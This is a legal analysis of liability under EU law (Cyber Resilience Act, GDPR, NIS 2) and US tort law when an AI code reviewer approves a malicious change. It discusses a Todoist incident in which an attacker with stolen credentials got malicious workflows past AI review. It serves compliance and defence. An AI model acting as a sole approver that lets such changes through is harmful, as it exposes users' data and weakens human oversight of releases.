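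Whether the Act covers software depends largely on where the software runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, explains that the Act covers an app installed on a phone but not software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses. The Act therefore covers the photo app from the earlier examples. It doesn't cover the invoicing software if customers use it only in a browser, though larger cloud companies have security duties under a separate EU directive, NIS 2. If the invoicing firm also offers a phone app that needs its servers, the app is a product under the Act and those servers are part of it. The Act doesn't cover the insulin pump because medical devices have their own rules.

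The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products that were already on the market. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). These main duties apply to older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. Even then, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the manufacturer does not have to bring the whole product into compliance. A photo app released in December 2026 must therefore meet the reporting rules now, but may not have to meet the main duties for years.

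The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed but dates the current version 20 November 2024, the day the Act was first published, which suggests corrections rather than new rules. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* repeated the original dates.

### The duties an AI approval affects

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | Where an AI approval matters |
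|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify the product's security risks and act on them from planning to maintenance | The assessment should cover a stolen developer account and a reviewer that misses the attacker's change |
| Secure development | Build the product with a level of security that fits the risks, and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities | The merge rule helps keep malicious code out of a release |
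| Due diligence on components | Check that other people's code, including free open-source code, does not weaken the product | The AI may approve a pull request that adds a library nobody has checked |
| Technical documentation | Describe how the firm designs, builds and tests the product, and keep the file for at least ten years | The file should explain what approves changes and how the firm knows that this works |
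| Vulnerability handling | List components, test regularly, fix flaws promptly and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years | AI approval can speed up a repair, but a bad repair can add a new flaw |

A malicious change that nobody noticed is not a known vulnerability. Whether the firm "knows" of it is less clear if one model inside the reviewer flagged the code and the product then discarded the warning. The firm could argue that no person saw the warning, but that argument would be weaker if Copilot had posted a comment in the firm's own repository and later closed it.

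Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance on the Act, a manufacturer's internal build systems do not count as remote data processing, so they are not part of the product. Orrick says the same of the systems that distribute security updates, but *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security consultancy Schutzwerk, says the guidance probably makes a manufacturer's own update service part of the product. In either case, the manufacturer must still develop and produce the product securely, and it would struggle to explain how it does so if an attacker can change the build scripts with one automated approval.

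### Whether an AI can be the only approver

The Act requires a level of security that fits the risks, and the manufacturer must be able to show an authority how it achieved this. It does not specifically require a second person to read each change. A firm should have little trouble justifying AI approval of corrections to its help pages, but AI approval is harder to justify for payment code, login systems and workflows that hold production credentials.

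According to Schutzwerk, the Commission's guidance means that a firm cannot rely on cost, commercial strategy or its own tolerance for risk alone to show that it has dealt with a risk adequately. A firm may have adopted AI approval because of a backlog of pull requests, but the backlog does not show that the approval is safe. The Commission approved the guidance on 27 July 2026, and InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026) records its publication in the EU's Official Journal on 17 November. The guidance is not binding, but authorities are expected to follow it.

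The firm would need evidence about the reviewer itself. The tests a buyer might negotiate with a vendor would help too, especially if the firm gave its human reviewers the same changes and compared the results. Orrick notes that mechanically repeating the same tests does not satisfy the duty to test products regularly, because the manufacturer must check whether new threats call for new tests. An authority could reasonably expect the firm to do the same when testing a reviewer on which the product's security depends.

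The firm could make a reasonable case for relying on its AI reviewer if, for example, the AI caught 90 of 100 planted attacks and its engineers caught 70. The case would be stronger if workflows had few permissions and a separate system checked each release, but it would be weak without such test results. A firm that let Copilot alone approve changes to production credentials would also have to explain in its technical file why it ignored GitHub's advice to add a human review.

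Official standards may eventually settle some of this. A firm that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Official Journal has listed the standard. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, found none listed in July. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first supporting standard on 18 November, but a standard's publication alone does not create the presumption. Of the standards still to come, the one on secure development is the most likely to affect who or what may approve a change.

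### Two views of AI coding under the Act

The Commission has written little about AI and the Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick reports that the Commission's guidance does not address the Act's overlap with the EU's AI Act, though later guidance might. The Commission also published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI in July, but Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) concludes that neither the guidance nor the plan creates new duties. Firms therefore have to apply general rules to AI approvals, and lawyers and vendors have begun to offer their own interpretations.

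In *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?*, the law firm Bristows argues that a company will find it hard to comply with the Act if much of its code comes from "vibe-coding", in which people accept AI-written code without necessarily reading or understanding it. For example, a broad request to an AI coding tool can add several new libraries to a program, and if nobody examines them, the manufacturer has not done its due diligence. Bristows also warns that prototype code that seems to work often ends up in the finished product. It sees no likely conflict with the Act if people keep control, and suggests that "two pairs of eyes (one human, one machine)" may improve security.

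Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* points out that the Act sets the same requirements for code written by a person, an AI assistant or an autonomous agent, and concludes that the manufacturer should check every change against the same standards. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial reason to describe compliance this way. The legal point is still sound, because the European Union deliberately made the requirements "technology-neutral" and no article reserves approval for humans.

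The two views conflict less than they seem to. Bristows objects to missing checks and records, which would be a problem even if humans had written all the code. Sonar's principle still requires the manufacturer to prove that its checks work. The two would differ over a firm with excellent test results, complete records and no human reviewer. Bristows expects trouble where a firm relies on AI to reduce human review, while under Sonar's principle that would be acceptable if the checks were good enough. Sonar has the better reading of the Act's text, but Bristows is probably right about most firms today, because few will have evidence that their checks work.

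### When the reviewer is itself a product

The AI reviewer's vendor has its own duties under the Act if the reviewer is a product with digital elements. Whether it is one depends on how the vendor supplies it.

If the customer installs the reviewer on its own machines, as with the self-hosted version of CodeRabbit, the reviewer is a product under the Act and the vendor is its manufacturer. If the installed tool cannot complete a review without sending code to servers that run the vendor's own software, the Act covers those servers too. A model that another company developed and runs on its own servers is outside the vendor's product, although the vendor should still assess it as a dependency. The model provider may therefore have no duties under the Act for a model that it offers only as an online service.

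The Act does not normally cover a reviewer that runs entirely as an online service, so it probably does not cover Copilot's approvals on GitHub's website. GitHub also supplies Copilot as an extension that developers install in their code editors. The extension is a product, but a review requested on the website is not obviously one of its functions.

The Act does not cover a reviewer that a firm builds only for its own use, because the firm does not supply it to anyone. It therefore does not cover Doistbot, even though Doist counts as Doistbot's manufacturer under EU product liability law. Building the reviewer in-house does not reduce a firm's duties to users, because the firm must still meet the Act's requirements for the app it sells.

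An installed reviewer could also be subject to stricter rules. The Act lists categories of "important" products, including software that searches for malicious software, and lets their manufacturers assess their own compliance only under certain conditions. A product belongs to a category if its core functionality matches, and Orrick notes that promotional material can help establish that functionality. A general reviewer that comments on style and bugs probably does not qualify, but one advertised mainly as a detector of malicious code is more likely to, even if the software is nearly the same.

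These distinctions put most of the Act's burden on the deploying firm. If it ships an installed app and buys AI code review as an online service, it must account for the security of every release, while the vendor whose reviewer approved the malicious change may have no duty under the Act to help. The firm therefore has to secure test results, logs and notice of model changes through its contract with the vendor.

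### Reporting a malicious change

A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. An actively exploited vulnerability is a weakness in the product that an attacker is known to have used. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect important data or functions. It is also severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code entering or running in the product or a user's systems.

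This last rule is the most relevant to AI approvals because it can apply even if no one has been harmed. The Act's recitals describe incidents in a manufacturer's development or production processes that increase the risk to users, such as an attacker getting malicious code into the channel for security updates. Suppose an AI reviewer approves a malicious change, the firm merges it, and an engineer finds it an hour before release. The firm may still have to report the incident because it could have led to malicious code in the product. The firm would have much less reason to report if the reviewer had blocked the pull request and the attacker had achieved nothing else.

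*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the stages of reporting. The manufacturer files each report once on ENISA's online platform, which sends it to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA as well.

| Stage | Deadline | Main contents for a severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the firm suspects a malicious act, and where in the EU the product is available |
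| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | What happened, an initial assessment, and what the firm and its users can do |
| Final report | One month after the notification | Severity, likely cause, and the measures taken |

The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the event and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

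The reporting period starts when the firm becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, not at the first suspicious sign. According to Schutzwerk, the guidance is that the firm should assess a warning without delay, and it becomes aware once that assessment establishes the facts with reasonable certainty. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, gave two examples of events that do not automatically require a report. A published method of attack is not an exploited vulnerability if nobody has been seen using it, and ransomware at a customer is not a severe incident if it cannot affect the product's security.

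A firm should record when it reached that certainty, because the platform does not. cyberresilienceact.eu found that the form for severe incidents has a field for when the firm detected the incident, which can be hours earlier. An authority that saw only the form could mistake an on-time report for a late one.

### Whether Todoist had to report

Todoist's apps were on the market before the attack in November 2026, and the reporting duty covers older products. Users install the apps on their phones and computers, and the apps rely on Todoist's servers to synchronise tasks, so the servers are very probably part of the product. The attacker copied account records from the servers and could run commands on them. The incident therefore looks severe, because it affected the product's ability to keep important data confidential.

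The changes the AI reviewer approved are harder to classify. They altered workflows, which the guidance treats as separate from the product, and Todoist says nobody changed the app's code. But an attacker who had got malicious workflows past review and collected more credentials might have been able to put malicious code into a later release. That possibility could have made the incident severe before the attacker touched any user data.

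The deadline depends on when Todoist became reasonably certain that something serious had happened. Its monitoring raised the alarm at 17:01 UTC on 23 November. By 20:27 UTC the next day, the company had added a check for data theft to its reviewer, so it presumably knew by then. The early warning was therefore due between 17:01 on 24 November and 20:27 on 25 November. The notification was due two days after that, and the final report is due in late December.

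Todoist has not said publicly whether it filed either report. Its silence is weak evidence that it broke the reporting rules, because firms do not have to publish these reports.

The Snowflake flaw would not have been reportable on the known facts. Wiz found it in June, before the reporting duty began, and the recitals exclude weaknesses that researchers find while testing in good faith.

### Fines and who imposes them

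National market surveillance authorities, chosen by each member state, enforce the Act. They can demand documents, order a firm to correct a product and, if necessary, have it withdrawn or recalled. If a firm's only product is one app, an order to stop supplying it could cost the firm more than any fine.

The maximum fine depends on which rule the firm broke and on its worldwide turnover in the previous year:

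- For breaches of the essential security requirements or the manufacturer's main duties, including reporting, the maximum is €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is higher.
- For breaches of most other duties, such as those of importers, it is €10 million or 2%.
- For giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, it is €5 million or 1%.

The percentage determines the highest maximum fine only for firms with turnover above €600 million. A firm with turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €50 million, while firms with €40 million and €400 million both face a maximum of €15 million. Actual fines should usually be lower, because authorities must consider the seriousness of the breach, the firm's size and any fines that other authorities have imposed for similar breaches. Under the EU definition, small companies have fewer than 50 staff. Authorities cannot fine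 them for missing the 24-hour deadline, but can fine them for missing the later ones.

The reporting duty began in September 2026, but the article on fines does not apply until December 2027. On a plain reading, an authority could not use that article to fine a firm for missing a reporting deadline in November 2026. National law might provide another penalty, and a firm that ignored the duty for more than a year would be in a poor position once the fines begin.

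The vendor of an online reviewer does not face any of these fines for a malicious change in someone else's app. The deploying firm might try to recover its fine from the vendor under their contract, but the contract's caps and exclusions would apply as they would to any other loss. Some national laws also bar firms from passing regulatory fines on to others.

### From a breach to a damages claim

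The Act does not give victims a right to compensation. A family that loses its photos has to claim under product liability law or another national rule. A breach of the Act can help the family prove a defect, because a court presumes one if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. This would be of little help to the Berlin family in the earlier example, who lost their pictures before the Act's main duties applied. If the maker of an app released in 2028 had not assessed the risk of a stolen developer account, that failure would help users argue that the app broke the Act's security requirements.

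Reports to the authorities could also become evidence. The final report on a severe incident must identify the likely cause, so a firm might have to write that its AI reviewer approved the malicious change and that no person read it. Under the Act, reporting does not by itself increase a firm's liability, but the facts in the report could still be used against the firm. A claimant could ask a court to order disclosure of the report, and the firm would probably argue that it was confidential. Freshfields advises manufacturers to record the reasons for their security decisions, since those records can support a later defence.

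German law may offer another way to recover losses, because it allows damages against someone who breaks a statute intended to protect people like the claimant. These damages can include purely financial loss. If a German court decided that the Act is such a statute, a wholesaler whose installed software failed might recover lost income that product liability law does not cover. The Act's main duties do not apply yet, so courts have had little occasion to consider the question.

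Approved consumer organisations can enforce the Act through the EU's rules on representative actions, which let them sue on behalf of many people. They could ask a court to stop a firm from supplying an insecure app, without showing that any particular user had lost money. To claim compensation, they would need a right to it under another law, such as product liability law. They could seek the court order and compensation in one action. The wholesaler could not join, because these actions protect only consumers.

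### Open-source stewards

Many commercial products contain open-source libraries whose maintainers sell nothing. The Act mostly exempts these maintainers, but it has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as some foundations, that provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use and help to keep it viable. Individuals cannot be stewards, so the volunteer with the picture-resizing library has no duties under the Act.

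A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, and severe incidents that affect systems it provides for development. If a foundation runs a library's repository and build system, and an attacker gets a malicious change through them, the foundation may have to report it. The Act does not specify who must approve changes, but a security policy that ignored AI approvals would be hard to defend if the project relied on them.

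Authorities cannot fine stewards for any breach of the Act. It is uncertain when stewards must start reporting. ENISA already includes them in its instructions for the platform, but the article that sets their duties is not one of those that apply early, so a steward could argue that it has until December 2027.

A company does not become a steward just by publishing code for free. Orrick explains that open-source software counts as commercial if the company uses it to make money from other products or services. Snowflake's free connector would therefore probably make Snowflake a manufacturer with the full set of duties. If a company sells one version of its open-source software and gives away another, it can be the manufacturer of the paid version and the steward of the free one. A single AI approval of a change to code that both versions share could expose the company to a fine that may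 reach €15 million or more for the paid version, but no fine for the free one.

A company that builds the library into its own product does not take over the maintainer's duties, but its product must still be secure. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, notes that the company must exercise due diligence and report vulnerabilities in the library to whoever maintains it.

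## Leaked personal data: claims and fines under EU law

Data theft is probably the most likely result of a malicious change, because passwords and personal details are worth money to an attacker. EU product liability law excludes leaks, so people whose details an attacker copies have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR entitles them to compensation and lets public authorities fine the firm. It also applies to firms outside the EU that offer services to people there.

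A company's duties under the GDPR depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. The maker of the photo app is the controller of its users' account details. The invoicing firm is the controller of its own customers' logins but a processor of the names and bank details that the wholesaler enters. Controllers and processors must both take "appropriate" technical and organisational measures to keep data secure.

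### What a hacked firm has to prove

In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that attackers had broken into the tax agency's systems and that personal data held there was on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail, assault or kidnap her. Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), whose judgment in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) is still the leading ruling on what each side must prove after a hack.

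The judges held that a successful hack does not by itself prove poor security, because the GDPR requires controllers to reduce the risk of a breach, not to eliminate it. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. If it can't, it escapes liability only by proving that its failure did not cause the damage, and showing that the attackers were outsiders is not enough.

A national court first identifies the risks and how likely and severe they were. It then decides whether the firm's measures suited those risks, considering the state of the art and the cost. According to the CJEU, the national court must examine how the firm applied its measures and what effect they had in practice. A written policy requiring a second reviewer to check every change is therefore weak evidence if that reviewer was software that nobody had tested.

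This burden of proof helps people whose data leaked from a firm like Todoist. They do not have to work out which safeguard failed, because the firm has to defend its security as a whole. Even if Todoist proved that its AI reviewer's mistake made no difference, it would still have to justify its workflows' permissions and its decision to keep the old password hashes.

A firm is also unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the AI reviewer. In a 2024 case against juris, a German legal information company, the CJEU held that a controller cannot escape liability merely because an employee ignored its instructions. A firm should hardly be in a better position when the mistake came from software it chose and configured.

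### Whether an AI approval helps or hurts

The GDPR does not require a human reviewer, and an AI reviewer that works alongside one should help the firm's defence. The state of the art also changes, so if AI reviewers come to catch attacks that engineers routinely miss, a firm that relies on engineers alone may have to explain why it does not use AI reviewers.

An AI approval weakens the firm's defence if the AI replaced a human check and the firm never measured how much protection it lost. The GDPR lists regular testing among its security measures. A firm that had never tested its AI reviewer with a sample change that steals data would struggle to prove that the reviewer was an appropriate safeguard, especially if the vendor's documentation advised adding a human review. Public statements can also damage a defence, and a claimant against Todoist would quote its chief executive's remark about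 missing guardrails.

Cost is a legitimate consideration, but it may not do much to excuse a firm for skipping human review. If 100 of a firm's 4,500 monthly changes affect workflows or login code, and a person needs 20 minutes to review each, the reviews take about 33 hours a month. That is little work to protect the data of several hundred thousand people.

| Evidence | How it would help | What would weaken it |
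|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Shows that the firm considered a stolen developer account before it enabled AI approvals | The firm wrote it after the attack |
| Test results | Show how often the reviewer caught planted attacks | The vendor has since changed the model |
| History of merge settings | Shows that a person had to approve the most dangerous changes | An administrator removed that rule without giving a reason |
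| Permissions and alarms | Show that one bad approval could not expose everyone's data | The alarm came hours after the theft |

### How much harm is enough

A claimant needs a breach of the GDPR, some damage, and a causal link between them. Unlike product liability law, the GDPR covers purely financial loss, so if a thief uses a leaked password to empty a user's bank account, the user can claim the money. The wholesaler cannot normally claim its own lost income under the GDPR, because the law protects people's data and not a company's business.

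Most people affected by a large leak lose no money. In the Bulgarian case, the CJEU held that fear of misuse can itself be damage, even if nobody has misused the data, but the national court must check that the fear is well founded. The harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. A month later, in a case against the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn, the CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough. Staff had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person but got them back within about half an hour, apparently before that person had read them.

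The CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) concerned a bank that had disclosed a job applicant's failed salary negotiations to someone else. heise online's *Job application data breach* reported that worry or anger can count as damage if the claimant proves that he actually felt it, and that the seriousness of the bank's fault cannot affect the amount of compensation. This fits a June 2024 ruling about a hacked trading app, in which the court confirmed that compensation is meant to make up for harm, not to punish, according to Bristows' *GDPR more CJEU decisions on compensation for non material damage*.

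In March 2026 the CJEU (2026) returned to the subject in a dispute over a request for access to personal data. According to CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR*, claimants must prove damage, but losing control over their data can count as damage. After a leak, claimants can usually prove this loss of control by showing that an attacker copied their private data.

### What German courts award

German courts have ruled on how much compensation people are owed for losing control of their personal data. Strangers used Facebook's phone-number search to collect data about its users, and in April 2021 data on more than 500 million of them appeared online, according to DLA Piper. One user demanded €1,000. 2B Advice's *Facebook scraping* (2024) reports that a court in Bonn awarded €250, but an appeal court in Cologne then awarded nothing because it did not accept that loss of control alone was damage.

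Germany's Federal Court of Justice disagreed with the Cologne court in November 2024. It sent the case back for another hearing and suggested about €100 in compensation (Insurance Journal, *Facebook Users Affected by Data Breach Eligible for Compensation*, 2024). Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the user also won a ruling on compensation for future damage. Such a ruling could be worth more than €100 to someone whose stolen password leads to fraud three years later.

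The same court confirmed in November 2025 that loss of control is enough, this time after data from a music streaming service appeared on the darknet (Clyde & Co, *GDPR damages after darknet publication*, 2026). Lower courts have set limits. In a March ruling on unwanted marketing, a higher regional court held that nobody loses control of data that was already public or that carried no realistic risk of misuse (Freshfields, *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim*, 2026). Courts have sometimes awarded much more than €100 for other kinds of harm. In 2025, for example, a court in Leipzig awarded €5,000 against Meta for tracking a user across other websites. Elsewhere in the EU, courts have both accepted and rejected claims for loss of control (Allnutt and Becker, 2026).

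Under this approach, users whose email addresses were already in a dozen earlier leaks might get no compensation from a firm that leaked them again. Users whose password hashes leaked have a better claim, particularly if they used the same password elsewhere. Users would have the strongest claims if an attacker searched their private notes for the keys to their cryptocurrency wallets.

Small awards add up if enough people claim. If the invoicing firm leaked the details of 300,000 people in Germany and each won €100, it would owe €30 million. If 2% of them won that amount, it would owe €600,000 plus legal costs, which can easily exceed the award in a €100 case. Collective actions by consumer associations could raise the share of people who claim.

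### Fines

National data protection authorities can fine a firm up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the specific duty of security. The same failure may also breach the GDPR's general principle that personal data must be secure, for which the maximum is €20 million or 4%. An authority must show that the firm acted intentionally or negligently. It then considers the seriousness of the breach, the kind of data, the firm's precautions and how the firm responded.

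How careless a firm was therefore affects its fine but not the compensation it owes. Suppose two firms leak the same data after their AI reviewers approve a malicious change. One had tested its reviewer and narrowly failed to meet the standard, while the other had turned on AI approvals without testing. They owe their users the same amount, but the second firm should expect a larger fine.

In 2018, attackers used stolen credentials to break into British Airways' systems and add malicious code to its website, which then sent them customers' payment details. The attack affected more than 400,000 customers. In 2020 the British data protection authority, which was still applying the GDPR alongside its EU counterparts, fined the airline £20 million and criticised its lack of safeguards such as multi-factor sign-in.

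### When the tool vendor or model provider is liable

The tool vendor and the model provider are usually liable for neither compensation nor fines, because they took no part in processing the leaked data. The GDPR requires controllers and processors to compensate victims, and the AI reviewer read only source code, not the account records that the attacker copied from the firm's servers. Approving code is not an operation on personal data, though a claimant could argue that a vendor becomes "involved in processing" when its tool's approval lets the theft happen. That reading would also make almost every supplier of security software a potential defendant.

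The position changes if the reviewer handles personal data:

- Developers sometimes copy real customer records into a repository for testing. If the vendor stores those records and an attacker takes them from its systems, the vendor is probably a processor with its own duty of security.
- A firm may give the reviewer access to a live database so that it can test changes. If an attacker then extracts data through the reviewer, the vendor's handling of that data becomes part of the case.
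- A vendor or model provider may keep personal data from the code and use it for its own purposes, such as training a model. It is then a controller for that use.

A model provider that receives such records from the vendor can become a processor too. A processor owes compensation if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors, including the duty to keep data secure, or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If a controller and a processor are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, as under product liability law. The person harmed can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

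The invoicing firm and the wholesaler also share liability in this way. If the invoicing firm leaks the bank details of the wholesaler's customers, those customers may be able to sue either company, and the wholesaler would try to pass the cost to the invoicing firm. The invoicing firm would normally have only a contract claim against the tool vendor. If that claim were capped at $108,000, as in the earlier example, the firm would bear most of a €600,000 bill.

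### Duties under NIS 2

NIS 2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services, applies whether or not an attack involves personal data. The sectors it covers include energy, digital infrastructure and ICT service management (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The directive generally excludes small companies. Software that runs online can count as a cloud service, so an invoicing firm with 80 staff may have duties under NIS 2 even if its browser-only product is outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

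Companies covered by NIS 2 must develop and maintain their systems securely. A 2024 Commission regulation details this duty for cloud providers, among others, who must document changes to software in operation and, depending on the risk, test and assess the changes before putting them into use. An AI approval might form part of that assessment, though the same doubts arise as under the Cyber Resilience Act.

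A company must also consider the weaknesses of its direct suppliers and how securely they develop their products. This gives the invoicing firm another reason to negotiate for test results and notice of model changes. If the vendor chose the model, the model provider is not a direct supplier, so the firm may have to get information about the model through the vendor.

Senior managers must approve the company's security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must allow them to be held liable for breaches. But a repository administrator can switch on AI review without their approval. If the board approved a policy of human review and an engineer later let an AI reviewer replace it, the managers would have to explain why nobody told them.

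The maximum fine under NIS 2 is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" companies, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones. In each case the higher figure applies. If a data protection authority has already fined a company for the same conduct, the NIS 2 authority cannot fine it again. NIS 2 does not itself give victims a right to compensation.

### Proposed changes to both laws

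The GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to report a breach to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would extend this to 96 hours, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus package* explains that firms would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. A leak of wallet keys would surely still qualify, but a leak of email addresses alone might not. The Commission did not propose changing the duty to keep data appropriately secure or the right to compensation.

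Member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. They rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU reporting portal and want one in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament has not agreed a position. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business lobby, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks have paused because of a split in the largest political group. One malicious change may still require separate reports under the GDPR, NIS 2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.

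The Commission proposed amendments to NIS 2 in January 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, companies could use cybersecurity certificates to help them comply. Covington's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance* adds that more non-EU companies would have to appoint a representative in the EU, and that member states would have 12 months to adopt the changes. A certificate might help the invoicing firm argue that its security was adequate, but not if the assessors finished before the firm let an AI reviewer approve changes.

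## Negligence and product claims in the United States

The United States has no national equivalent of the GDPR or the EU's product liability directive. US victims of a malicious change rely mostly on tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. State courts have developed most of this law, so the same attack can give victims a good claim in one state and none in another.

Suppose the invoicing firm and the wholesaler are both American. The firm's AI reviewer approves a malicious change to payment code, and the wholesaler can't send invoices for a week. If the wholesaler sues for negligence, it has to prove duty, breach, causation and a recoverable loss.

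### The claim against the deploying firm

Courts readily recognise a duty of care where carelessness could injure people or damage their property, but they disagree about whether that duty extends to personal data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer had to take reasonable care to protect the staff records it stored on internet-connected computers. A year later, Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty to safeguard personal information, in a case against a state agency that had emailed thousands of people's details to the wrong recipients.

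Breach depends on what a reasonable firm would have done. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Under this test, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. At $100 an hour, the 33 hours a month needed to review the firm's 100 most sensitive changes would cost about $40,000 a year. With $30 million at stake, the review is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than about 0.13 percentage points. Courts seldom make this calculation explicitly, and nobody knows the true probability, but the threshold is low enough that a firm that dropped human review of its payment code has reason to worry.

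Showing that competitors had also dropped human review would not be a complete defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

To prove causation, the wholesaler has to show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the loss. The claim fails if a competent engineer would also have missed the change, because removing the engineer then made no difference. It also fails if the malicious workflow did its damage before anyone reviewed it, as may have happened at Todoist.

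### Whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain

The firm will also argue that the attacker caused the loss. A deliberate crime can be a superseding cause, which is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. But it usually isn't one if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape liability merely because a burglar caused the loss.

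Firms review code partly to stop sabotage, so a malicious pull request is close to the broken-lock case. The firm has a better argument if the attacker used a weakness in the model that no researcher had described. Even then, the wholesaler could argue that the theft of a developer's account was foreseeable and that the firm should have limited the damage one bad approval could cause.

Defendants who argue that an attacker's crime was a superseding cause may have to wait a long time for a ruling on that defence. The case note *Negligence* (2026) describes a suit by Cavalry, a company that lost all its electronic data after a ransomware attack. The defendants raised this defence, but the judge declined to decide it early in the case because it depended on facts such as foreseeability. A software firm in the same position would have to hand over its review logs and merge settings before it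 knew whether the defence worked.

### The economic loss rule

The wholesaler's biggest problem is that its loss was purely financial. Under the economic loss rule, a claimant generally cannot recover such a loss in negligence, partly because businesses can allocate it by contract and partly because a single mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. California's Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 2019, holding that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away.

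The exceptions vary by state. California sometimes allows a claim if the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant specifically and the harm was foreseeable. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed the claim in *Dittman* because the employer's duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. The wholesaler could try either argument, but a court will probably tell it to rely on its contract with the firm.

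The result may be different if the attack destroys data. In the Cavalry case, the judge decided that a complete loss of electronic data was "sufficiently tangible" to count as property damage, so the economic loss rule did not apply. The claimant could also sue for careless performance of a contract, though the judge expected the contracts to affect the claims later. By the reasoning on property damage, a wholesaler could sue in negligence if a malicious change wiped its invoices, but not if the change locked it out for a week and it then recovered everything, even if the lockout cost more.

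### The vendor and the model provider

The deploying firm faces the same rule if it sues its tool vendor in negligence, because its losses are mostly financial and the two companies have a contract. The wholesaler has no contract with the vendor, but it has to explain why the vendor owed it any duty.

The closest comparison is to an auditor, who also examines and approves someone else's work. American courts let some outsiders who relied on a careless audit recover financial losses, but California's Supreme Court limited this in 1992 to people the auditor meant to influence. An AI reviewer's approval is meant for the deploying firm's developers, and the wholesaler never saw it, so the comparison probably defeats the wholesaler's claim. The claim might be stronger if the vendor had issued a security badge for the firm to show customers.

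A patient injured by a sabotaged insulin pump has a more promising claim. A company that undertakes a service for another can owe a duty to third parties if it should recognise that the service is necessary to protect them. This rule covers physical harm, and courts have applied it to safety inspections. The patient would still have to show that the vendor's carelessness increased the danger, that the vendor had taken over the pump maker's duty to check the code, or that someone relied on the review.

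A vendor would probably breach its duty of care by doing something like releasing a reviewer without testing it on malicious code, or discarding warnings the model produced. Warning users to add a human review, as GitHub does, would help the vendor.

The model provider is even further removed from the claimant. It sells a general-purpose model to a vendor that writes the instructions, and a court may find that it owes no duty to the customers of the vendor's customers. The claimant would need to show a fault specific to the provider, such as releasing a new model version that it knew was worse at spotting stolen credentials. To prove causation, the claimant would also have to show that a better model would have flagged the malicious change under the vendor's instructions, and that the product would have passed the warning on.

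### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The largest American lawsuit over a faulty software update, Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike, involves no attacker. On 19 July 2024 an update to Falcon, CrowdStrike's computer security program, crashed more than eight million Windows machines. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million.

Delta (2024) alleged in its complaint that CrowdStrike had released the update without testing it, without a way to reverse it and without sending it to a few customers first. Delta also said that it had not enabled automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. According to a CrowdStrike quarterly report (2026), Delta's claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and strict product liability.

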